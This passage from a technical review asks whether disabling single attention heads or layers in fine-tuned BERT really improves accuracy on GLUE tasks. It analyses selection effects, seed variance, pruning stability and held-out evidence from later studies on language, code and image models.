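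This comparison may be too harsh, because Card and colleagues looked at separately trained models, whereas a masked BERT shares almost everything with the intact one and probably agrees with it more often. Higher agreement greatly increases power. In one of their examples, one model is truly 2 points better than the other, the two agree on 90% of cases, and the test set has 500 examples. The power is only about 0.25. If the models agreed on 97.5% of cases, 500 examples would be enough for adequate power. However, these estimates are for models with around 92% accuracy, and weaker models, such as the RTE one, tend to agree less.

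More important for the 2019 claim, low power also means that a small test set detects a modest real effect mainly when luck inflates it. In the same worked example, the significant comparisons overstated the true 2-point improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, the factor was 1.1. So even if disabling the first layer does help on RTE, the true gain is probably smaller than 3.2 points.

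The problem also affects newer, larger datasets. On the leaderboard that Kotawala examined, 11 of 40 rankings were based on gaps too small to be reliable given the number of questions. In one case, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version 0.054.

### The best of 144 heads

Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the gain, even if no one runs a significance test. The inflation is easy to calculate for MRPC, given a few assumptions.

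Suppose that no head has any real effect on accuracy, and that disabling a head changes eight of the 408 predictions (about 2%). Each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The net gain in correct predictions is then zero on average, but it is eight with probability 1/256 and at least six with probability 9/256.

Over 144 independent heads, the chance that at least one gains eight is

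$$1 - \left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{144} \approx 0.43$$

and the chance that at least one gains six or more is 0.994. Some head will almost certainly gain at least four. The expected gain of the best head is therefore

$$4 + 2 \times 0.994 + 2 \times 0.43 \approx 6.85$$

examples, or 1.7 points, although every head is useless to remove. The reported gain of 1.2 points is smaller than that.

The result does not depend on the assumed 2%. If disabling a head changed only five predictions at random, the best of 144 heads would still gain 4.98 examples on average, which is almost exactly the reported figure. As a rough check, the best head on RTE gained at most three correct answers, since 1.2 points was the largest single-head gain on any task. Three changed predictions per head could produce that by chance. On both tasks, the best single-head result is about what we would expect if disabling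 a head changed around 1% of predictions at random.

Kovaleva and colleagues stress that disabling some heads helped on all seven tasks. This is weak evidence of a real effect, because chance alone would also be expected to produce an improving head on every task. If disabling a head changes eight predictions, each equally likely to be a fix or a break, any one head has a 36% chance of raising the score when disabled, so about 52 of the 144 would do so. The best gain from chance should also shrink in points as the development set grows. If 2% of predictions changed on the full MNLI set, with even odds of a fix or a break, the best head would gain about 37 examples, or only 0.4 points.

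The assumption of even odds is reasonable because the predictions that change most easily are those near the model's cutoff. In a yes-or-no task with a well-placed cutoff, about half of these are wrong to begin with, even though most of the model's predictions are right.

Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed language models and counted how many answers changed. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, about as many in each direction. They traced this to the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choice. Answers with small margins changed more often, and wrong answers had smaller margins on average. For one 70-billion-parameter model, compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers to a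 set of exam questions and 5.0% of the right ones.

The weakest assumption is that the 144 heads are independent. They belong to the same checkpoint and are tested on the same examples, so disabling many of them will change the same close predictions in the same direction. If disabling either of two heads always changes the same predictions, the two amount to one try, and the calculation above overstates the selection effect by counting them separately.

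Assuming that the heads are independent doesn't overstate the gain expected from chance by much unless their effects overlap severely. If the 144 heads are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, disabling the best one still gains about 5.1 examples by chance, and with 12 it gains 4.5. In the extreme case, where disabling any head changes the same eight answers in the same way, all heads show the same gain or loss, so picking the best one makes no difference.

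### Why would a random head help?

The selection effect can't explain why disabling a random head helped on average on MRPC and RTE.

The average gain is also hard to explain by independent random changes. If disabling each of 144 heads changed eight predictions at random, independently of the other heads, the average gain would have a standard error of only 0.24 examples. On MRPC, an average gain of half an example, or 0.12 points, would be two standard errors above zero. The actual average was not published, but even a small gain could be enough to rule out pure, independent noise.

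Chance could still explain the gains if the intact model's score was unluckily low, because all 144 comparisons use that score as their baseline. The argument below is that this could happen, but it doesn't establish that it did happen with the 2019 checkpoints.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of the 277 RTE examples are close calls, on which any slightly different version of the model has an even chance of being right. The expected number of correct answers among them is 20, but this checkpoint gets only 16. About 13% of checkpoints would do that badly or worse by chance. If masking a head changes the model just enough to redecide a quarter of the close calls at random, then on average it redecides six of the 24 wrong answers and corrects three, and redecides four of the 16 right answers and breaks two. Masking any head therefore gains one example on average, even though no head is harmful.

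Masking heads gives an unlucky checkpoint another chance to get its close calls right. A lucky checkpoint with 24 correct close calls would lose one example on average from the same masks, so most heads would look useful. Over many tasks, disabling random heads should help about as often as it hurts. The paper names two tasks out of seven where it helped, and does not suggest that this was typical.

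The same mechanism could contribute to the gain from disabling the first layer on RTE. A mask strong enough to re-randomize all 40 close calls would gain four examples on average. If masking each of the 12 layers did this independently, the best would gain about nine, the reported number. The match means little because the example's numbers are made up, but the calculation shows that an ordinary amount of bad luck, combined with picking the best of 12 layers, could produce a gain of 3.2 points.

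Experiments support one part of this argument. Dutta and colleagues found that close calls are the answers most likely to change, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the density of margins near zero determines how many decisions change. Neither study examined BERT with single heads disabled or bears on whether the 2019 checkpoints were unlucky. The intact MRPC and RTE models' slightly low scores are consistent with the argument, but the gaps are too small to confirm it.

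A researcher who runs several checkpoints and keeps the one with the best development score will tend to keep one that scored well partly by luck. Disabling heads should then lower that score on average. Kovaleva and colleagues don't mention choosing a checkpoint this way, but if they did, the argument that chance could explain the gains is much weaker.

A poorly set cutoff for predicting "paraphrase" could also explain the gain, without luck or harmful heads. The MRPC model's accuracy and F1 imply that it made about three times as many false positives as false negatives. Some bias toward predicting "paraphrase" is normal when 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. But if the bias was too strong, any mask that slightly reduced it would raise the score, and the gain could carry over to new examples. Moving the cutoff would then be a simpler fix than disabling a head.

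Another fine-tuning run would, by chance, get different borderline examples right. If disabling random heads still helped on average over many runs, an unlucky baseline could no longer explain the gains.

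## Do the same heads matter in every fine-tuning run?

Nobody seems to have checked whether the 2019 gains recur in other fine-tuning runs, but several studies have measured how much the scores and the important heads differ between runs.

It is easy to misapply those results. Scores on the small GLUE tasks can vary by a point or more between seeds, so a gain of 1.2 points might look like noise. But Kovaleva and colleagues compared two versions of one checkpoint, intact and masked. Both versions come from the same seed, so a good or bad run affects both scores. Here are invented scores for three runs:

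| Run | Intact model | Head A disabled | Head B disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 63 (+1) | 65 (+3) |
| 2 | 65 | 66 (+1) | 64 (−1) |
| 3 | 68 | 69 (+1) | 67 (−1) |

Disabling head A adds exactly one point in every run, even though the intact scores differ by up to six points, so variation between seeds doesn't cast doubt on that gain. Disabling head B adds three points in run 1 but lowers the score by one point in each of the other runs. A researcher who trained only run 1 would accurately report a three-point gain for that checkpoint, but someone who fine-tuned BERT again and disabled head B would probably lose a point. Run 1 also has the lowest intact score, as one would expect if the gain came from an unlucky baseline.

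Seeds matter for two other reasons. A gain from disabling a head has little practical value if fine-tuning again with another seed would raise the score as much. The gain may also be specific to one checkpoint rather than to the task, as with head B. Testing this requires measuring how much the gain from disabling the same head varies between runs, which is different from how much the scores vary.

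*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) calls an experiment paired if each altered model has an unaltered counterpart based on the same pre-trained checkpoint, and lists head pruning as an example. According to the paper, the question for any such experiment is whether the change works reliably or its effect comes from the quirks of one model.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

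Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times, changing only the random seeds between runs. One seed set the starting values of the output layer and another set the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on MRPC, RTE and CoLA, for 625 runs on each, and made 225 runs on SST-2, which is larger.

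Dodge and colleagues' best RTE run scored 77.3 on the development set. Two earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model, so trying more seeds was enough to gain about seven points. On MRPC, their best run had an average of accuracy and F1 of 91.4, compared with earlier results of 90.7 and 88.0. They also calculated the expected best score for any given number of runs. On the small tasks, this was well above the expected score of a single run and was still rising after hundreds of runs.

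The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 6.1 on MRPC, but only 0.28 on SST-2. The RTE and MRPC figures include failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer. Successful runs also differ from one another, and *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) treats the failures and this remaining variation as separate problems.

BERT-base is more relevant because the 2019 study used it. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned the same uncased version with five seeds per task. Accuracy averaged 63% on RTE, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 84% on MRPC, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On the other five tasks from the 2019 study, the standard deviation rounded to zero.

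More recently, Zhou, Savova and Wang tested RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT-large, also with five seeds per task (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, 2025). They call their measure of spread a variance, but their formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations, in points.

Their highest standard deviation, 18.22 for RTE, is for the version in SuperGLUE, a later and harder set of tasks, where accuracy averaged 69.6%. Some of these runs probably failed, since two runs at about 47% and three at about 84% would give roughly this average and spread. On the GLUE version, which has almost the same number of training examples, Zhou and colleagues used half the learning rate, and the standard deviation was only 0.47.

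The table sets the 2019 results beside the standard deviation between runs, all in points:

| Task | Change reported in 2019 | BERT-base, 5 runs | BERT-large, 225 or 625 runs | RoBERTa-large, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | +3.2 (layer 1) | 3 | 6.9 | 0.47 |
| MRPC | +1.2 (best head) | 1 | 6.1 | 0.93 |
| STS-B | +0.1 (best head) | Under 0.5 | – | 0.30 |
| SST-2 | Not stated in the text | Under 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
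| QNLI | Up to −0.2 (probably layer 1) | Under 0.5 | – | 0.16 |
| MNLI | Up to −0.2 (probably layer 1) | Under 0.5 | – | – |
| QQP | Not stated in the text | Under 0.5 | – | 0.07 |

The two largest gains are each about one standard deviation of BERT-base's scores across runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five new runs should be about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, which is 3.5 points on RTE and 1.2 on MRPC. So someone who only wanted a higher development score could have gained about as much from five new runs as from searching through heads or layers. Masking does slightly better in this comparison on RTE. The 2019 checkpoint, which already scored 64.6 against an average of 63, reached 67.8 with the first layer disabled, while the best of five new runs would average about 66.5.

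On the larger tasks, scores vary so little between runs that a half-point gain from disabling one head would stand out. Kovaleva and colleagues may have found gains of that size on some of these tasks, but their text doesn't give the numbers.

These averages also help to judge whether the 2019 baselines were unlucky. The MRPC checkpoint's accuracy of 82.3% is nearly two points below the average of the five later runs, which is consistent with bad luck. The RTE checkpoint was slightly above average, which suggests otherwise. However, five runs are few, and the 2019 and later runs may have used different learning rates.

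On MNLI, QNLI and QQP, the later runs averaged 84%, 92% and 91%, 5 to 12 points higher than the 2019 models. Runs on these tasks vary by less than half a point, so an unlucky seed very probably doesn't explain the three 2019 models' low scores.

### Are some runs really better?

A higher score does not necessarily mean a better model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. With full-length training, the run that scored best on one half was no better than average on the other. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points on the other.

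Jordan concluded that for BERT-base, too, keeping the best of many fine-tuning runs would only overfit the examples used to choose it. BERT-large was an exception, with real differences in quality between runs.

The results from Zhou and colleagues allow a rough check of this on GLUE, which they did not make themselves. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, Jordan gives the variance of the accuracy on $N$ examples as

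$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

On a yes-or-no task, two runs give different answers to example $i$ with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. So if two runs differ on a share $D$ of the examples on average, the standard deviation between runs should be

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2N}}$$

Any real difference in quality between runs would make the actual spread larger than this.

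| Task | Examples on which two runs differ | Predicted standard deviation (points) | Actual standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% (20 of 277) | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| MRPC | 7.8% (32 of 408) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | 1.9% (17 of 872) | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| QNLI | 3.2% (173 of 5,463) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| QQP | 4.0% (1,617 of 40,430) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The prediction is very close on MRPC, QNLI and QQP. On these tasks, the RoBERTa runs seem to have been about equally good and to have differed only in which examples they got right. The low figure on RTE could easily be due to chance, since there were only five runs. SST-2 is harder to explain, but the F1 scores of the same runs had a standard deviation of only 0.36, close to the prediction.

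For BERT-base on RTE, however, some runs may have been better than others. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points. If every run guessed each answer independently with a 63% chance of being right, the standard deviation would be only 2.9 points, and real runs agree with each other far more than independent guesses would, which should make the spread from chance even smaller. Still, five runs are too few to be sure.

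The agreement figures also indicate roughly how many answers are borderline. The invented RTE example in the previous section had 40, each with even odds, so two runs would differ on about 20 of them. Zhou and colleagues found that much disagreement for RoBERTa-large, and a weaker model such as BERT-base probably has more borderline answers. There are easily enough for a mask to gain nine by luck, whether or not that happened in 2019.

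### Which heads survive pruning?

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 fine-tuned BERT models with similar test scores and found that they generalized very differently. Similar scores are therefore not evidence that two runs rely on the same heads.

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with five seeds per task and checked whether the same heads remained after pruning each time. For each fine-tuned checkpoint, they estimated how important each head was and zeroed the least important 10%, along with one feed-forward network. They repeated this as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original development score, then moved on to pruning heads alone and finally feed-forward networks alone.

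They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares several sets of labels with what chance would produce. Here each run gives every head one of two labels, kept or removed:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the fraction of run pairs that give a head the same label, averaged over all heads. $\bar{P}_e$ is the fraction that would match if labels were assigned at random and each label kept its overall frequency. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

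Across the tasks, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. If every run kept 72 of the 144 heads, two runs would share 36 of them by chance. With a kappa of 0.15 they would share about 41, and with 0.32 about 48.

Prasanna and colleagues concluded that the surviving networks are unstable and depend more on the random seed than on how useful particular pre-trained weights are for the task. Agreement between runs is low but well above chance. With 144 heads and five runs, kappa would have a standard error of only about 0.03 if the labels were random. Some heads survived in all five runs. Part of the agreement may come from runs favoring the same layers rather than the same individual heads, since on QNLI, for instance, the most important heads tended to be in the early and middle layers.

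They also used Cochran's Q test and reported that it did not show the five sets of surviving heads to be "significantly similar". This result is hard to interpret because Cochran's Q, in its usual form, tests whether the share of "yes" outcomes differs between conditions applied to the same items. With heads as the items and seeds as the conditions, it would test whether some runs keep more heads than others. If two runs each kept 72 heads with none in common, the test would show no difference between them. Kappa is better evidence on whether the same heads survive.

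Their explanation for the instability is that most heads have similarly low importance scores, so at any stage of pruning many different heads could go with about equal success. Small differences between runs then decide which ones do. This seems plausible, and it doesn't require heads to take on new roles in each run. Prasanna and colleagues also found that the types of attention pattern in BERT changed little during fine-tuning. A low kappa is therefore compatible with heads that do much the same thing in every run, as long as most of them matter little. (How well such pruned networks do after retraining is a separate question, which comes up later.)

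For comparison, Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, pruned individual weights from small image classifiers. They started several runs from identical weights and varied only the randomness in training, much as in fine-tuning. The surviving weights overlapped barely more than expected by chance. When they removed some of that randomness, the overlap rose above chance. BERT's heads seem somewhat more stable across runs, perhaps because pre-training has already given some of them distinct roles, but the comparison is weak because heads and single weights are such different units.

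### Would disabling the same head help again?

None of this measures a gain from disabling a head. A head that survives pruning is not necessarily helpful, and one that pruning removes is not necessarily harmful. Prasanna and colleagues used an importance score that Michel and colleagues had proposed:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ measures how wrong the model's answer is on example $x$, and $\xi_h$ is the switch for head $h$. The derivative estimates how much the loss would change if the switch moved slightly. The head reduces the loss on that example if the derivative is negative and increases it if the derivative is positive.

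But the importance score uses the absolute value, which discards the sign. A head that makes the model much worse gets a high score, just like one that makes it much better, so pruning tends to keep it. A head that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half also scores high. The score is sensible for finding heads that can be removed with little effect, but it can't identify harmful heads.

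Pruning also zeroes many heads at once, while the 2019 study made attention uniform in one head or layer at a time, so the kappa values are only indirect evidence of whether the 2019 gains would recur in other fine-tuning runs.

Heads that matter a lot seem to recur across fine-tuning runs more than heads that hardly matter. Some heads survived in all five runs, and two heads mattered for both STS-B and RTE in the 2019 study, even though those two models came from separate fine-tuning runs. Prasanna and colleagues also found more overlap between tasks than expected by chance, with MRPC and QNLI sharing over half of their surviving heads and feed-forward networks.

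The best head to disable is less likely to recur across runs. If disabling most heads makes little difference, many will have nearly the same effect, and a few borderline answers will decide which one gives the largest gain. In another run, it would probably be a different head. A head that substantially harms performance on the task would be an exception, since it should stand out in every run. Kovaleva and colleagues may have found such a head, but they apparently tested only one checkpoint per task, so they couldn't show that they had.

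The finding that disabling a random head helps on average on MRPC and RTE would hold even if the ranking of heads changed completely between runs. A change in the average effect could undermine it, but the kappa values don't measure that.

### Separately pre-trained models

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same published BERT, so a given head, such as head 5 in layer 3, has the same starting weights in every run. Models that researchers pre-train separately don't share these weights. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 to do the same job in two such models.

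Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of a small text-generating model, each pre-trained with nine seeds. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 steps in every training run, but their positions varied considerably between runs.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 model designs with up to 12 layers, most of them 50 times with different seeds. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of another model for the head with the most similar attention. In one eight-layer design, the best matches had an average similarity of 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth, on a scale where 1 means identical attention patterns. The token vectors that the heads update were more stable than the heads.

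Bali and colleagues also removed single heads and found that in later layers the unstable heads tended to matter more for performance, although the correlations were small and noisy. This pattern would make it harder to reuse one model's list of heads in another. However, they studied text-generating models trained from scratch, so their results are weak evidence about how much BERT's heads change in a few passes over a GLUE dataset.

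A claim about one particular head in BERT can therefore apply only to models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. The result for the first layer on RTE could apply more widely, since every BERT-base has a first layer. That would be fairly easy to test, because Sellam and colleagues have released 25 versions of BERT-base pre-trained with different seeds. Anyone could fine-tune them on RTE, make the attention in the first layer uniform, and count how many improve.

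## Do the gains hold on examples not used to choose the head?

The 2019 gains may be inflated by the selection effect, because Kovaleva and colleagues apparently chose and scored their best heads on the same development examples. The standard remedy is to choose the head on one set of examples and measure the gain on another. Nobody appears to have done this for the gains on MRPC and RTE, but there is one such test on BERT and several on other models.

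To see why separate sets work, suppose that disabling head $h$ truly changes accuracy by $g_h$, the average over an unlimited supply of similar examples. On the selection set, the researcher sees $g_h + e_h$, where $e_h$ is luck and averages zero for any head picked in advance. The winner $w$ is the head with the largest sum. Lucky heads are more likely to win, so the average of $e_w$ is above zero. On the held-out set, the same head shows $g_w + e'_w$. This new luck comes from examples that had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero again:

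$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain on selection set}] = \mathbb{E}[g_w] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e_w]}_{\text{selection effect}}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain on held-out set}] = \mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

In the earlier calculation for MRPC, disabling the best of 144 useless heads gained almost seven correct predictions on average. On another 408 examples, the expected gain from disabling that same head would be zero.

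Using separate sets to choose the head and measure the gain also guards against an unlucky baseline. A checkpoint that happened to get too many borderline examples wrong on the selection set is unlikely to be as unlucky on other examples. Ordinary noise remains, though, so a small held-out set still gives an imprecise estimate. The selection effect also returns if the researcher tries several heads on the held-out set and reports the best one.

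### Keeping one head per layer in BERT

Michel and colleagues ran the test on BERT, fine-tuning the model on MNLI and zeroing all but one head in a layer. For the accuracy changes reported earlier, from −0.96 to +0.10 points, they chose the heads and scored the models on the same development examples. They then chose heads again using 5,000 random training examples and scored the resulting models on the development set.

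| Layer reduced to one head | Head chosen on the development set | Head chosen on 5,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 7 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 12 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| The other seven | −0.96 to −0.01 | The same |

The largest gain, about ten of 9,815 examples in layer 2, disappeared. Disabling the head chosen on separate data instead reduced the number of correct predictions by two. In nine of the 12 layers the result was identical, presumably because both sets of examples led to the same head. The result fell in the other three layers, but this isn't informative in itself because the heads chosen first were already the best in their layers on the development set.

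Averaged over the 12 layers, choosing the head on separate data reduced the gain on MNLI by only 0.02 points. One would expect a small selection effect on MNLI, because its development set is about 35 times the size of RTE's and the noise in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If disabling a head changed the same share of answers on both tasks, chance would shift an RTE score about six times as far as an MNLI score.

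Layers 7 and 10 kept their gains of 0.05 and 0.07 points, or five and seven examples. Even if these gains came from correcting that many answers without breaking any, the p-values would be 0.06 and 0.016, so neither could have met the threshold of 0.01 that Michel and colleagues used. They found no significant change in any layer. Focusing on these two layers is also a second round of selection, because the development set showed which of the 12 had gained.

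Some of the effects reported as not significant could still be real. The loss of 0.96 points in layer 9 is about 94 examples. An unpaired t-test would give p ≈ 0.07 for that loss, but in a paired test it would be significant at 0.01 unless more than about 1,300 answers had changed. Michel and colleagues say only that they used a t-test, so it may have been the weaker, unpaired kind.

Another weakness is that the examples used to choose the head came from the training set. BERT had probably seen them during fine-tuning, and a head's effect on them may differ from its effect on new examples. So the head chosen this way may have been a little worse than one chosen using 5,000 new examples.

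The gains held up less well in Michel and colleagues' English–French translation model, which has 18 attention layers, six for each of three kinds of attention. When they used the same 2013 news texts to choose the one head to keep in a layer and to score the result, the score rose for nine of the 18 layers, by up to 0.24 BLEU. When they kept the same heads but scored the model on 2014 news texts, it rose for only three layers, by at most 0.09. Two of those three were among the original nine, whose average change went from +0.13 to −0.17 (calculated here from the published tables). Differences between the two years' texts may explain some of this drop, but it is consistent with the selection effect.

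### The same head on other kinds of text

A second experiment by Michel and colleagues gives the 2019 claim more support. MNLI has another development set, called "mismatched", whose texts come from different kinds of sources than the training data. They went back to zeroing one head at a time in the same fine-tuned BERT, and compared each head's effect on the matched and mismatched sets. The two effects had a correlation above 0.5. The correlation was also above 0.5 for the translation model, which they tested on news and on a collection of noisy text.

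If the effects of single heads were pure luck, there would be no correlation, because the two sets contain different examples. Suppose that a head's real effect is the same on both sets and that the noise is equally large on both. The expected correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the real effects across heads and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. A value above 0.5 means that more than half of the variation between heads on one set is real, at least for this checkpoint. That seems fairly strong evidence against the view that disabling single heads just reshuffles a few close calls.

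The correlation is much weaker evidence that removing a head can help, because it covers all heads, and a few important ones could produce most of it. Suppose that 140 of the 144 heads have no real effect, and that removing any one of the other four lowers the score by 0.7 points. If noise moves every score by about 0.1 points, as it would if removing a head changed 1% of the answers at random, the correlation would be about 0.57, even though no head would be worth removing.

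Michel and colleagues emphasize the heads with the largest effects, which tended to have the same effect on both sets, and conclude that the most important heads are "universally" important. Testing whether the gains hold would require counting how many of the heads whose removal raised the matched score also raised the mismatched score when removed. They plot the data for this but don't report the count. Both sets of scores also come from a single checkpoint, so the correlation doesn't show whether removing a head would have the same effect after another fine-tuning run.

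### A held-out test on general-purpose models

The strongest test so far is the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They used versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 that have about 3 billion weights and were trained by their developers to follow instructions. Llama has 672 heads and the others have 576 each. They tested the models on arithmetic, short programming problems (MBPP), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and picking the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag).

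They chose which heads to disable using a discovery set of 2,000 examples, or 374 for MBPP. They zeroed each head in turn, then tried the 165 pairs and groups of three that the ten best heads make. If two heads gave equal gains when zeroed, they preferred the one whose removal turned fewer correct answers wrong. They fixed the final choice, which could also be a single head, before measuring its gain on the held-out examples.

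This search tries more than 700 options per model and task, so the winner's score on the discovery set should be well above its true value. The held-out gains don't depend on that score. In points, they are:

| Task | Held-out examples | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | +13.1 | +1.4 | +6.3 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | +2.35 | +2.14 | +2.54 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | +1.29 | +1.63 | +2.14 |
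| MBPP | 500 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +5.2 |

All 12 results are gains. If removing the chosen heads had no real effect, each result would be about as likely to be a loss as a gain, and 12 gains would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of occurring. The results aren't fully independent, because the three models answered the same questions, but chance is still unlikely to explain them.

The main text reports no significance tests or counts of fixed and broken answers, but the held-out sets are large enough that the BoolQ and HellaSwag gains are probably not due to chance. The smallest BoolQ gain is 70 questions and the smallest HellaSwag gain is about 130. Either would be significant at 0.01 unless more than a fifth of all answers had switched between right and wrong, which would be a lot for disabling at most three heads. Two of the MBPP gains, eight and nine programs out of 500, are less certain. The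 smaller one would be significant at 0.05 only if the masked model got no more than two previously correct programs wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how stable the chosen heads and their gains are across different discovery samples. They describe one choice per model and task, and another 2,000 examples might have led to other heads and a larger or smaller gain. Their results table also omits the gains on the discovery sets, so readers can't see how much selection inflated those gains.

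These gains may come from conflicts between tasks, which are more likely in a general-purpose model than in a fine-tuned BERT, so they don't necessarily show that Kovaleva and colleagues were right. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, training on two conflicting tasks can produce a head whose removal improves one of them.

Fine-tuning has already had a chance to turn down harmful heads in BERT. The switch $\xi_h$ scales a head's output, and fine-tuning can do the same by shrinking the head's output projection. If turning down a head would reduce the errors on RTE's training examples, training tends to push the weights in that direction. This suggests that harmful heads should be rarer, or less harmful, than in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the task. Some may still remain, because three passes over 2,490 examples may not be enough to turn a head down, and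 what helps on the training examples may not help on new ones.

### Mathematics, code and images

Other recent studies report gains from disabling heads, but they differ a great deal in how they chose and tested the heads. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* is about mathematical reasoning. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) is about models that complete computer code. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is about CLIP, which matches images with descriptions.

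| Study | Examples used to choose heads | Examples used to measure the gain | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, single heads | 500 questions (MATH500) | The same 500 | No |
| The same paper, choosing a head for each question | 1,500 training questions per dataset | Test questions | Yes |
| Katzy and colleagues | Up to 10,000 code samples per task | 2,000 completions per setting | Not stated |
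| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 image–text pairs | Test sets, and whole datasets | Yes for the test sets |

In the mathematics study, the researchers broke down the accuracy of four language models by subject. The most striking gain was 16 points in counting and probability, from removing one head of a small Qwen model. But the published scores for that subject differ by multiples of about 2.6 points, which implies that it had about 38 questions, so the gain would be about six more correct answers.

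The researchers then picked the best head for each subject and layer and found consistent gains across all four models. Picking the best head would produce gains even if removing heads only changed answers at random. If removing a head changed four of 38 answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong, the best of 12 independent heads would gain about three correct answers on average, or 8 percentage points.

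The same paper also describes SPRINT, a method that predicts which heads to remove for a given question. The researchers trained it on separate questions, which avoids the selection effect. But they counted a question as solved if any of up to $N$ attempts was right, each with a different head removed, and this rewards variety as well as accuracy. Even with one attempt, the models differed in more than the missing head, because the intact model picked its words with some randomness while the pruned models always took the most likely word. The results support the method, but they don't isolate the gain from removing a head.

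Katzy and colleagues chose heads less directly. They trained a classifier to predict, from the attention patterns of a StarCoder2 model, whether the model's next piece of Java code would be correct. Then they zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier's predictions, from one head up to 800 at a time. For each setting they used 1,000 completions that the intact model got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. In the best case, predicting the end of a line with the largest model, zeroing heads increased the number of correct completions by 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000, which is the gain quoted in the abstract.

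They don't specify whether these completions were separate from the classifier's data, and they chose the best number of heads using the same 2,000 completions. Chance still can't explain the result. Even if all 2,000 answers had changed at random, with gains and losses equally likely, a net gain of 271 would be six standard deviations above zero. They also zeroed equal numbers of random heads, a control the 2019 study lacked, and performance gradually fell.

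It is less clear how much the 13.6% gain would help in practice, because half the completions were wrong by design. A model in normal use might be right 80% of the time. It would then have four correct answers for every wrong one, so the mask would have more to break and less to fix. The net gain of 271 on the balanced sample would become a loss for this model if the mask had broken more than about 90 of the 1,000 correct completions. Kovaleva and colleagues scored their models on ordinary development sets, so their gains don't have this problem.

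The closest parallel to the 2019 experiment is a test on CLIP. The smallest image encoder that Lin and colleagues tested has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base. They disabled each of its 144 heads in turn by cutting the head's attention to the parts of the image by 90% and shifting that attention to a summary token similar to [CLS]. On 1,000 image–text pairs with Chinese descriptions, disabling the best single head raised average recall, which measures how often the right image is among the top results, from 79.9 to 81.1. This 1.2-point gain is the same as the largest gain from disabling one head on MRPC.

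Lin and colleagues then took all the heads that had helped when disabled individually and disabled them together. Recall rose by 2.6 points on the pairs used to choose the heads and by 1.5 points on a separate test set. The gain was about 40% smaller on the test set, though the two sets may also differ in other ways. Two larger versions of the model gained 1.4 and 1.6 points on the test set, which makes the remaining gain less likely to be luck. They don't give a test-set result for the best single head, which would have been the closest comparison to the MRPC figure.

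Combining heads in this way doesn't always work. When Michel and colleagues pruned many heads in order of their single-head scores, they got worse results than with the importance score described in the previous section.

Lin and colleagues' main method searches directly for a good combination of heads, and one version uses a genetic algorithm. In the last 30% of that version's search, the score on the selection pairs kept rising but the test results had stopped improving, so searching longer was only fitting those pairs.

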